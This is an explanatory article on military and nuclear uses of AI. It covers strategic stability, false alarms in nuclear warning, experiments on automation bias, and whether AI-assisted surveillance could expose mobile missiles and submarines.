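# Stabilising and destabilising national security uses of AI, and the risk that states race to the bottom on safety

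## What makes a national security use of AI stabilising or destabilising?

A national security use of AI is stabilising if it makes war between rivals less likely and destabilising if it makes war more likely. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI to watch for attacks, track rivals, advise commanders, steer weapons, and break into or protect computer networks. Much of the debate concerns nuclear-armed states, where a mistake would do the most harm. A related worry is that rivalry will push governments to deploy these systems before they are safe.

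Many uses could be stabilising or destabilising, and software that reads satellite images is one example. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia deploy, expired in February 2026, well after its inspections had stopped. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the two sides made eighteen visits a year until the pandemic interrupted them, and President Putin halted access in 2023. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes that satellites photograph air bases, ports and missile fields instead, and that AI detect, classify and count the nuclear bombers in the pictures. Each government would help by opening the doors of its missile silos when the other's satellite passed overhead.

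The United States military uses the same kind of software to find targets. Its Maven Smart System marks possible targets in live satellite and drone video, then lets the user compare the weapons within reach and order a strike. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what they could have managed without it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors and needless civilian casualties.

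Satellites take far more pictures than analysts can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's images. An AI system that can review them all can count bombers for a treaty or list them for an air strike. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls the resulting problem the transparency-security trade-off: to prove that its bases hold no forbidden weapons, a state has to reveal where the bases are, which gives its rival a list of targets.

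### The main uses

National security uses of AI fall into five broad kinds.

- Warning systems use AI to pick out signs of an attack, such as a missile launch, in data from satellites and other sensors.
- Surveillance systems find and follow a rival's forces, including mobile missile launchers and submarines.
- Decision-support systems give a commander or leader analysis or recommendations but do not themselves act.
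- Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack.
- Cyber tools find flaws in software, which an attacker can use to break in and a defender can repair.

These kinds of use overlap. Maven does both surveillance and decision support, and Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, consider AI advice on even the decision to go to war. According to Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the Pentagon currently focuses on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work more than on nuclear uses. But non-nuclear uses can still create nuclear risks, because nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. The United States, for example, relies on the same satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns in *Impact of Military Artificial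 Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that a state might respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack on its shared satellites as if it were an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

### Stability and the fear of a first strike

Strategic stability means that no rival feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. If two countries keep all their bombers on open runways, whichever attacks first destroys the other's planes on the ground, so each has a reason to strike first even if both would prefer peace. Each also knows that the other has this reason. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined whether such fears could multiply, so that two perfectly rational players, each afraid of what the other was afraid of, would be driven to an attack neither wanted.

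Now suppose that both countries move some of their weapons onto submarines that nobody can find. A surprise attack can no longer disarm either country, so the reason to hurry goes away. The submarines provide a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Deterrence depends on how much would survive such an attack, so a large bomber fleet that one raid can wipe out may deter less than a few hidden submarines.

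Definitions of stability differ in scope. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies the term to war in general, while Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, tie it to nuclear use. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* adds the condition that nobody has an incentive to build up a nuclear force. The pressure to strike first is a more useful main criterion for judging AI than the incentive to build up forces, since preventing an attack in the next ten minutes requires different measures from preventing a ten-year arms build-up.

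War can still happen in a stable situation but, as Horowitz puts it, only deliberately, because a government thinks its core interests leave it no other way. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, a government attacks first because it believes its rival is about to attack. Other wars begin by accident or misreading, when a warning system malfunctions, an officer acts without orders, or an army crosses a line it did not know its rival had drawn. SIPRI classes the pre-emptive strike as deliberate escalation (escalation is an increase in the scale or violence of a conflict, intended or not), which is fair in that somebody orders it. But the motive is fear, and AI can affect fear and ambition in opposite ways. Better intelligence about a rival's strength may deter a government that wants conquest by showing that the attack would fail, while better intelligence about where the rival's missiles are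 may prompt a pre-emptive strike.

### The security dilemma

What one state does to protect itself often frightens another, which may then arm in response. This problem, called the security dilemma, makes stability harder to keep.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the British and German navies before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany built its navy against Britain, but thinks the British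 overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were in every quarrel between the two countries.

The security dilemma is more severe for states that risk more by waiting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could leave an aggressor alone until his intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders, could not safely wait, and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. A secure second-strike capability protects a nuclear state roughly as the sea protected Britain. The state can tolerate ambiguous signs of a threat because no surprise attack can destroy its ability to retaliate.

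The offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, matters for much the same reason. Trenches and machine guns favoured the defender in the First World War, and a state that can rely on such defences does not need to match every gun its neighbour buys. At the League of Nations disarmament talks between the wars, the American delegates argued that tanks and mobile heavy guns had given the advantage back to the attacker, which made disarmament more urgent. President Roosevelt agreed. Jervis notes that this was a minority view, and its proponents may not have believed it themselves. The balance can be disputed even for physical weapons that are easy to observe.

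### Four tests

These ideas yield four questions to put to any national security use of AI.

A use of AI is destabilising if it rewards striking first. A system that can find all of a rival's missile launchers makes it more tempting to launch a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. The rival will fear such a strike more, even if no one is planning one. AI that protects a nuclear command network against hackers makes striking first less tempting, because retaliation becomes more certain. Scharre and Depp mention such protection as an area where American work continues.

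One factor is whether the use of AI gives people more or less time to decide. In the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. SIPRI sees this as a significant incentive for Pakistan to speed up its own responses with AI. Horowitz points out that software which recognises a launch sooner could give the person deciding how to respond more time. But this helps only if that person gets to use the extra time to think. If both armed forces use it to react faster, the crisis speeds up and decision-makers have no more time than before.

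Whether a use of AI is stabilising depends partly on whether it adds errors or removes them. Tired, angry and undertrained people make mistakes in war, and software may make fewer, but it will also make different ones. Engineers have to train a nuclear warning system on simulated attacks because there is no large collection of real ones, and a model that does well in the laboratory can fail badly when conditions change. Horowitz argues that the effect on errors also changes over the life of a technology. At first people expect more from it than it can deliver, and users are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence of their own. Later the technology improves, but its early failures have led people to trust it less than they should. With experience, trust comes to match performance. Horowitz presents this as a theory, since there is hardly any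 evidence yet from nuclear forces.

Jervis argues that the security dilemma eases when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The United States once refused to discuss limits on its defences in Hawaii because they posed no threat to Japan. Yet in 1932 the Germans claimed that French forts were offensive, with some logic, since a border that few men can hold frees the rest of the army to attack. AI is much harder to assess than a fort. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that as military strength moves into software, governments may find it harder to judge what a rival can do. Intentions also become less clear. If an autonomous vehicle opens fire in disputed waters, the other side may not know whether any human meant it to.

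The four tests can give conflicting results, and the results depend on the setting. Counting bombers at a known air base does well on all four. The location is no secret, so the count gives an attacker little new information. Nobody has to act on it within minutes, a miscount leads to a query at a joint commission, and both sides have agreed to the satellite monitoring. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues more generally that an agreement creates no new threat to the observed state if it relies on what another state can already see from outside. Tracking mobile launchers from minute to minute does badly on the first test whatever its owner intends, though much of the software might be the same.

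### Safety and the race to the bottom

The third test overlaps with safety. A military AI system is safe if it is reliable in the conditions where it will be used, someone has tested this before relying on it, an enemy can't easily tamper with it or its data, and people can understand, overrule and stop it. But a safe system can still be severely destabilising, as a surveillance system that reliably found every submarine would be. CNAS likewise warns that even AI systems that work properly could cause trouble between states.

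In a race to the bottom on safety, each competitor cuts testing and safeguards for fear of falling behind. All end up worse off, because their own systems and their rivals' systems are less safe.

CNAS describes this as another instance of the security dilemma. A government that suspects its rival of rushing a system into service shortens its own tests, which gives the rival reason to suspect the same. The pressure is greatest just before and during wars. Competition may have hurried poison gas into use in the First World War, and in the Second, Germany took money from proven technologies to pay for jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. These cases are good evidence of haste but weaker evidence of a race to the bottom, since Germany's bet on new weapons does not show that its enemies lowered their standards in reply. Armed forces also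 have a reason not to rush. Horowitz stresses that they want weapons that work, and that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems has been a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Researchers use formal models of races to study when the pressure to rush outweighs the desire for reliable weapons.

Analysts disagree about whether to call military adoption of AI an "arms race". In 2021, CNAS thought the fear of an arms race was overblown because AI was a general-purpose technology, like the computer or the internal combustion engine, and armed forces were spending fairly modest sums on it, much as they had long done on other information technology. Its collection *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* includes an essay called *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. SIPRI, by contrast, writes of military investments and deployments that fuel arms racing. Military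 spending on AI has also grown since 2021. A race to the bottom on safety can happen whether or not there is an arms race, because two armed forces that spend modestly on AI can still skip tests if each believes the other is skipping them.

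## Does AI in nuclear warning and command make accidental war more likely?

AI could cause an accidental nuclear war if it reported an attack that was not happening and a leader believed it. There is little direct evidence, because armed forces have barely begun to use modern AI in nuclear systems. But older computers have a long record of false alarms, and psychologists have run experiments on how people treat automated advice. This evidence suggests that better software could produce fewer false alarms, and that people would probably be worse at catching the ones that remained.

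### From sensor to launch order

Satellites watch a rival's missile fields for launches, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. Computers turn these signals into an alarm. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the alarm is genuine and report to senior commanders, who advise the political leader. If the leader orders a launch, a communications network carries the order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

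AI could enter at any of these steps. Software could search satellite data for launches, or combine satellite and radar data into a single assessment. A decision-support system could show the leader what is probably happening and what the options are. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, quotes American plans from 2022 for better attack warning and "advanced decision support", which he takes to include AI. A government could also let software send the launch order. Erskine and Miller call this kind of delegation automated self-defence, and distinguish it from software that only advises.

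Automation in nuclear forces goes back to the 1960s. In the American system for sending launch orders, a person had to start the process, but the order then went out to commanders in the field automatically.

### False alarms before AI

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers falsely reported a Soviet missile attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, computer tests and worn-out chips caused this and other false warnings in 1979 and 1980. American bomber and missile forces took alert measures in response. The Soviet leadership heard about the November alarm and complained to Washington of "extreme danger". A false alarm can frighten both sides, because one side's precautions may look to the other like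 preparations for an attack.

The best-known false alarm happened in September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a secret Soviet command centre near Moscow. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, reports that a siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the warning highly reliable, then reported more missiles, five in all. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had been trained to expect hundreds in a real American attack. He also distrusted the satellites, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual. He judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, largely on a guess. History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world* says that sunlight passing through high clouds had triggered the satellites' false warning.

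Whether Petrov prevented a war is less clear. According to a press account held by the National Security Archive, Petrov believed that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on that information. Petrov was several layers down the chain of command, and the alert had already gone up the chain automatically. Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command that only allowed the system to transmit a launch order. They would have decided to fire only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. False alarms were also fairly common, and officers had procedures for checking them.

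Podvig is persuasive about the procedures. But Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were terrible. If an officer had confirmed the alarm, his superiors would have had one less reason to doubt it at a time when they were ready to believe that the United States would attack.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was a Soviet system for retaliating even if an American attack had killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, and lay semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* cites Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it, on how it then worked. Once the system was on, sensors looked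 for the tremors, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected them, the system tried to contact political and military leaders. If it could not reach them, the decision passed to officers in a protected bunker. The officers could fire command missiles, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was, and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Thompson's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* describes it as a guarantee of automatic retaliation. The historian David Hoffman told ABC News that it was not fully automatic, because the bunker officers acted as a "human firewall". People disagree about whether those officers would have deliberated or simply obeyed their drill. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*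 compares Perimeter to a former American system of rockets that broadcast launch orders, which also needed a human decision.

Perimeter's purpose may have been more cautious than its nickname suggests. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* cites a Wired article in which two Soviet insiders said that the system's builders wanted to restrain their own leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation will happen anyway can wait when an alarm looks doubtful. Perimeter also responded to signs of explosions, such as ground tremors, instead of launches, so a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds would not have triggered it. It could still have failed dangerously, for example if a nuclear accident had coincided with a breakdown in communications during a crisis. But a system that makes retaliation more automatic can reduce the pressure to launch on a warning.

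### Arguments for and against AI in warning systems

The basic technical problem is that engineers have to train warning software on simulated attacks, and a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. If they had never considered sunlight hitting high clouds at an odd angle, they would not have trained the software to ignore it. An enemy, or a third party that wanted a war, could also feed the sensors false signals (spoofing), hack the system or corrupt its training data.

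People might be less able to catch the resulting errors. Horowitz's 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the fear that governments that trusted the software completely would reduce or eliminate their watch officers. If AI also speeds up conventional war, a government may worry that it will lose before it has time to decide anything. It could then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, or let lower-ranking commanders launch on their own authority. Either policy makes any false alarm more dangerous.

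Horowitz replies that many of these arguments depend on armed forces acting against their own interests. Leaders want to control escalation and do not want to limit their own options. Armed forces test their systems strictly, and they especially want control over weapons of mass destruction. He also points out that people make fatal mistakes without AI. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

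His point about control is a good reason to doubt that many governments will let software launch nuclear weapons. It is a weaker argument that advisory software is safe, because a president with sole authority to launch can still order a launch based on a false report.

Horowitz's other main reply is that faster detection can give a leader more time. Extra minutes could matter a great deal, because they allow another sensor to confirm or contradict the first. The value of this check depends on how likely an alarm is to be real.

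### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in a million. Over a million such days, there would be about 1 real attack and 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore have only about a 1% chance of being real, even though the detector seems extremely accurate.

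Bayes' rule gives the general answer. If *a* is the chance of an attack that day, *d* the chance that the detector catches an attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then:

chance that an alarm is real = (*d* × *a*) / (*d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*))

The table applies this to four situations, with *d* at 99% throughout.

| Situation | Chance of attack | Chance of false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
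|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Ordinary day, better software | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 50% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |
| Crisis, ten times as many false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |

Better AI helps most by cutting false alarms. Catching 99.99% of attacks instead of 99% would leave the chance that an alarm is real at about 1%, while cutting false alarms a hundredfold would raise it to 50%. Leaders would also face far fewer alarms. But an alarm with a 50% chance of being real is still a terrible basis for launching nuclear weapons. It would also be very hard to show that software had reached this standard, because one false alarm in a million days is one in about 2,700 years. Engineers would have to rely on simulations, which have the weaknesses already described.

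A better detector also cannot show how likely an attack was before the alarm. In the crisis case, the same alarm is 91% likely to be real only because an attack was more likely to begin with. Estimating that chance is a political judgement, and frightened people may put it too high. A crisis can also increase false alarms, because rivals move their forces in unusual ways and someone may try to deceive the sensors.

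An independent check changes the figures far more. Suppose a ground radar is as accurate as the satellite detector, but its errors have different causes. If both report an attack on an ordinary day, the chance that it is real rises from 1% to about 99%. If the radar detects nothing when missiles should be in view, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. In the crisis case, the same radar result lowers the chance from 91% to about 9%. Faster detection is therefore valuable if it leaves time for the radar check. But if one AI model interprets both sets of data, a single flaw could produce both alarms, and much of the benefit of a second check would be lost.

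### Would a person catch the error?

A human officer is also supposed to be an independent check, but experiments on automation bias suggest that people who work with an automated aid often stop checking for themselves.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students flew simulated flights, in which they kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others.

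Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They believed the aid was about 81% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain these errors.

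Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. But in nuclear warning one rare failure can outweigh any number of routine successes, so this improvement is a weaker reason to use the aid than it would be in most jobs.

In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs made as many of these errors as people working alone. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "verify" to each instruction. Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

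Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the airline pilots in a flight simulator shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they could have checked five other indicators. Afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

People's knowledge of AI may affect how readily they follow its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Among people with the least AI background (a mix of knowledge, familiarity and experience), 20% switched after AI advice. The figure peaked at 25% for people with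 somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure counts all switches, including those from wrong answers to right ones. Participants also got only about half of the practice questions right, so taking advice was often sensible.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later measured responses to correct and wrong advice separately. The study gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier questions, cadets switched their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made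 little difference to the public. Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

These results are encouraging, and the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. But the study does not prove that military training caused the difference, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Identifying a drawing of an aircraft is also much less stressful than deciding whether a nuclear attack has begun. Kahn and colleagues also cite a finding that is more worrying for nuclear warning, that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, cutting false alarms to a very low level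 would make people more likely to believe the ones that remain.

### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

In Horowitz's three stages, people first trust a new technology too much (the automation bias period), then too little (the trust gap), and finally about as much as it deserves (calibration). For the first stage, he cites the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after crews wrongly trusted the system's identification of targets. In nuclear warning, an officer in Petrov's position who trusted the system too much might believe a false alarm.

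Horowitz's example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War. Leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well, which probably hurt their army's performance. Too little trust could be dangerous in nuclear warning too, because officers might ignore software that correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz adds that a small trust gap might be useful here, as a hedge against automation bias.

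Horowitz thinks training can speed up calibration, and the results from West Point offer some support for this. He also acknowledges that early accidents can lead an organisation to reject a technology altogether.

The model fits nuclear warning less well than it fits rifles. Soldiers learn about a rifle by firing it many times. Warning officers can learn how often a system gives false alarms, but not how it performs in a real nuclear attack, so their trust may never become calibrated for the case that matters most. The accident that corrects people's overtrust could also itself be a nuclear war.

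### Which states would take the most risk?

Horowitz argues that whether a state chooses to use AI dangerously depends mainly on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to accept unreliable automation, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack may decide that slow human decisions are the greater danger.

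The United States fits this pattern well. It has reliable second-strike forces, and its senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016 the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, partly because of its nuclear mission. The 2022 plans for better warning and decision support show that a secure state may still automate parts of the chain, but those plans are much less risky than automatic launch.

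Russia is harder to classify. Perimeter fits the hypothesis if the Soviets feared that a surprise attack would kill the people who could order retaliation, since a large arsenal is useless if nobody can give the order. Russia has also shown interest in uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. In 2018 President Putin described an underwater one, now called Poseidon, that would carry a large nuclear weapon, though analysts disagree about how close it is to deployment. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's conventional weakness relative to the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That explanation is plausible, but it is different from doubt about a second strike.

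If the hypothesis is right, we might expect China to take more risks than the United States, because Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints where a rival could look for them. China has publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, but we can learn little from that about the software in its warning systems, so the Chinese case is weak evidence either way.

Horowitz suggests that Pakistan and North Korea may be more tempted by automation because they see themselves as vulnerable. Pakistan had less than a minute to assess an incoming Indian missile in 2025, which gives it a motive to automate but does not show that it has done so. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, although officers following a standing order could carry out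 such a strike without AI.

The type of government could explain much of the same pattern. Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and may prefer machines that cannot disobey. North Korea is both autocratic and vulnerable, while the United States is democratic and secure, so neither case can separate the two explanations. A vulnerable democracy that automated its nuclear launch system would better support Horowitz's view that vulnerability encourages automation, and a secure autocracy that did so would be evidence against it. If he is right, a rival's progress in tracking submarines and mobile missiles could increase the risk of accidental war even if the rival never planned to attack. The state being tracked could respond by adopting faster and less reliable ways of ordering a launch.

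## Does AI surveillance expose nuclear forces or reassure rivals?

Nuclear-armed states protect some of their weapons by hiding them, so software that helps a rival find those weapons could make a first strike more tempting. The same software can reassure a rival by showing that a country is keeping to a treaty or not preparing for war. The most recent technical studies suggest that missile submarines will stay hard to find for decades, but it is less clear whether mobile launchers on land will. A government that wrongly believes its weapons are exposed may still take dangerous precautions.

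### How nuclear weapons hide

A missile silo cannot move, so a rival can photograph it once and aim at it for years. A mobile launcher is a large truck that can fire its missile from many places. In a crisis it can leave its base and hide in forests or tunnels. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that concealment has guaranteed the survival of such weapons until now.

Missile submarines hide mainly by being quiet, because sound travels much further under water than light or radio waves. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear-powered submarines have become so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

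American missile submarines can spread out over tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay in bastions, which are protected waters near home where aircraft, ships and mines threaten any force hunting them. They stay there partly because American submarines have found them easier to detect, and partly because American allies are close to their ports.

### How AI could help find them

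One sensor can rarely track a moving weapon for long. A satellite might photograph a launcher as it leaves its base, then lose it under cloud. Radar can see through cloud, and a drone can search the roads. AI could compare these sightings, estimate whether they show the same vehicle, and predict where it went next. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how software might do this almost in real time.

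A navy could place sensors in advance at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and AI could suggest where to search. Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme, tried to build large ocean datasets and train software to track better than people can. Some useful data will come from civilians, and *Fluid Foundations* points out that climate research increasingly drives progress in ocean sensing.

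### How many weapons would survive?

If an attacker has a probability *p* of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all *n* launchers is *pⁿ*.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 0.6% | about 36% |
| 99% | about 37% | about 82% |

Small arsenals are the most exposed, because every extra launcher is another chance for the attacker to fail. To have an even chance of destroying an entire arsenal of 100 launchers, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.3% against each one. For an arsenal of 20, the attacker needs about 96.6%. An improvement of less than three percentage points therefore gives the attacker the same odds against an arsenal five times as large.

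These success rates are harder to reach than they look because an attack has several stages. If the attacker finds 97% of launchers, tracks 95% of those until the weapon arrives, and destroys 95% of the ones it tracks, its overall success rate is only about 88%, and its chance of destroying all 20 launchers falls to about 7%.

Independence is a strong assumption. A storm could hide many launchers at once, and a new kind of camouflage could fool the same software everywhere. In the extreme case, the software has a 95% chance of seeing through the camouflage and finding every launcher, and a 5% chance of finding none. The chance that none survives is then 95%, whether there are 100 launchers or 20. Shared causes like this remove much of the protection that comes from having more launchers. In this example, the attacker also runs a 5% risk of facing the whole arsenal, and it may not know in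 advance whether the camouflage has fooled its software.

### Finding launchers on land

A launcher can move after a sensor has found it. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes half an hour to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of the original sighting. That circle covers about 1,250 square kilometres, although roads would narrow the search. The attacker therefore needs either to keep tracking the launcher and send new coordinates to the missile in flight, or to use weapons that are already close by.

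Continuous tracking from space is difficult. Initial analysis in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* suggests that darkness and cloud leave crucial gaps, and that satellite radar is the most promising way to close them. Air Transport World reports that American agencies previously tried and failed to track moving ground targets with radar satellites, and have since planned a classified prototype.

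A state whose forces are being tracked can also take countermeasures. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) examined whether a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 launchers. Li concluded that relatively simple countermeasures might defeat persistent tracking, but that a nuclear attack could still destroy the launchers because the American arsenal was so large. Neither country could be completely confident of the outcome. Satellites and software have improved greatly since 2007, so Li's doubts about tracking are weaker evidence today than his point about countermeasures.

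Recent wars show that mobile and dispersed forces can suffer heavy losses. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Israel's Operation Rising Lion significantly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and Ukraine has attacked Russia's strategic bombers. But Israel combined intelligence, covert operations and conventional forces, so we cannot infer from its success how much AI tracking can do alone. Destroying most of an enemy's missiles is also a bigger achievement when they are conventional, because an attacker that destroys most of an enemy's nuclear missiles may still lose several cities to the rest.

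### Finding submarines at sea

A navy can detect a submarine without being able to hit it. Finabel (2026) reports that even at its peak, the American network of seabed listening devices could locate a submarine only to within a radius of about 97 kilometres. Patrol aircraft then had to search an area roughly the size of Belgium.

Stefanick works through a hypothetical search that strongly favours the hunter. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area he assumes for either the Russian or the Chinese bastions. The Americans know which fifth of the area each target is in and send two submarines to each. They always detect a target within 10 kilometres, never have a false alarm, and face no opposition.

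If the targets stayed still, the search would find all of them within 63 days. But a moving submarine can slip into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it within *t* days is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/63), or about 95% for 180 days. The chance of finding all five is 77% within 180 days and about 10% within 60. The hunters would also have to follow each submarine they found until they had found the rest, because sinking the first one would warn the others. American missile submarines patrol an area about ten times larger, so a similar search would take about ten times as long.

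Limited power restricts how long an underwater drone can follow a submarine. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved energy system that could travel about 2,800 kilometres at 9 kilometres an hour. That is less than 13 days of travel, whereas attack submarines can operate for months. Drones could follow a submarine in relays, but each would have to signal the next. If they can signal over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take around 100,000 drones, with many more in transit or under repair. A signal that carries that far would probably also reveal the drones to the submarine.

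AI does not remove the limits on detecting submarines. Sensors have to pick out faint sounds in a noisy ocean, and making them more sensitive also produces more false alarms. Above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can lose a target however much computing power it has. The country hiding its submarines can also use AI, and near home it has better training data, because its fixed sensors collect data continuously in the same waters and it knows where its own ships were. It can also use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Stefanick concludes that new technology will probably protect missile submarines more than it threatens them over the next 20 years.

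*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) similarly concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examines, only AI that processes passive sonar (sonar that listens without sending out sound) improves detection, and the gain is incremental. In a talk on the same research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explained that quantum sensors do not address the main limits on detection, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. He relied on unclassified research, so a secret breakthrough could prove him wrong. Warming may also make submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that it is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

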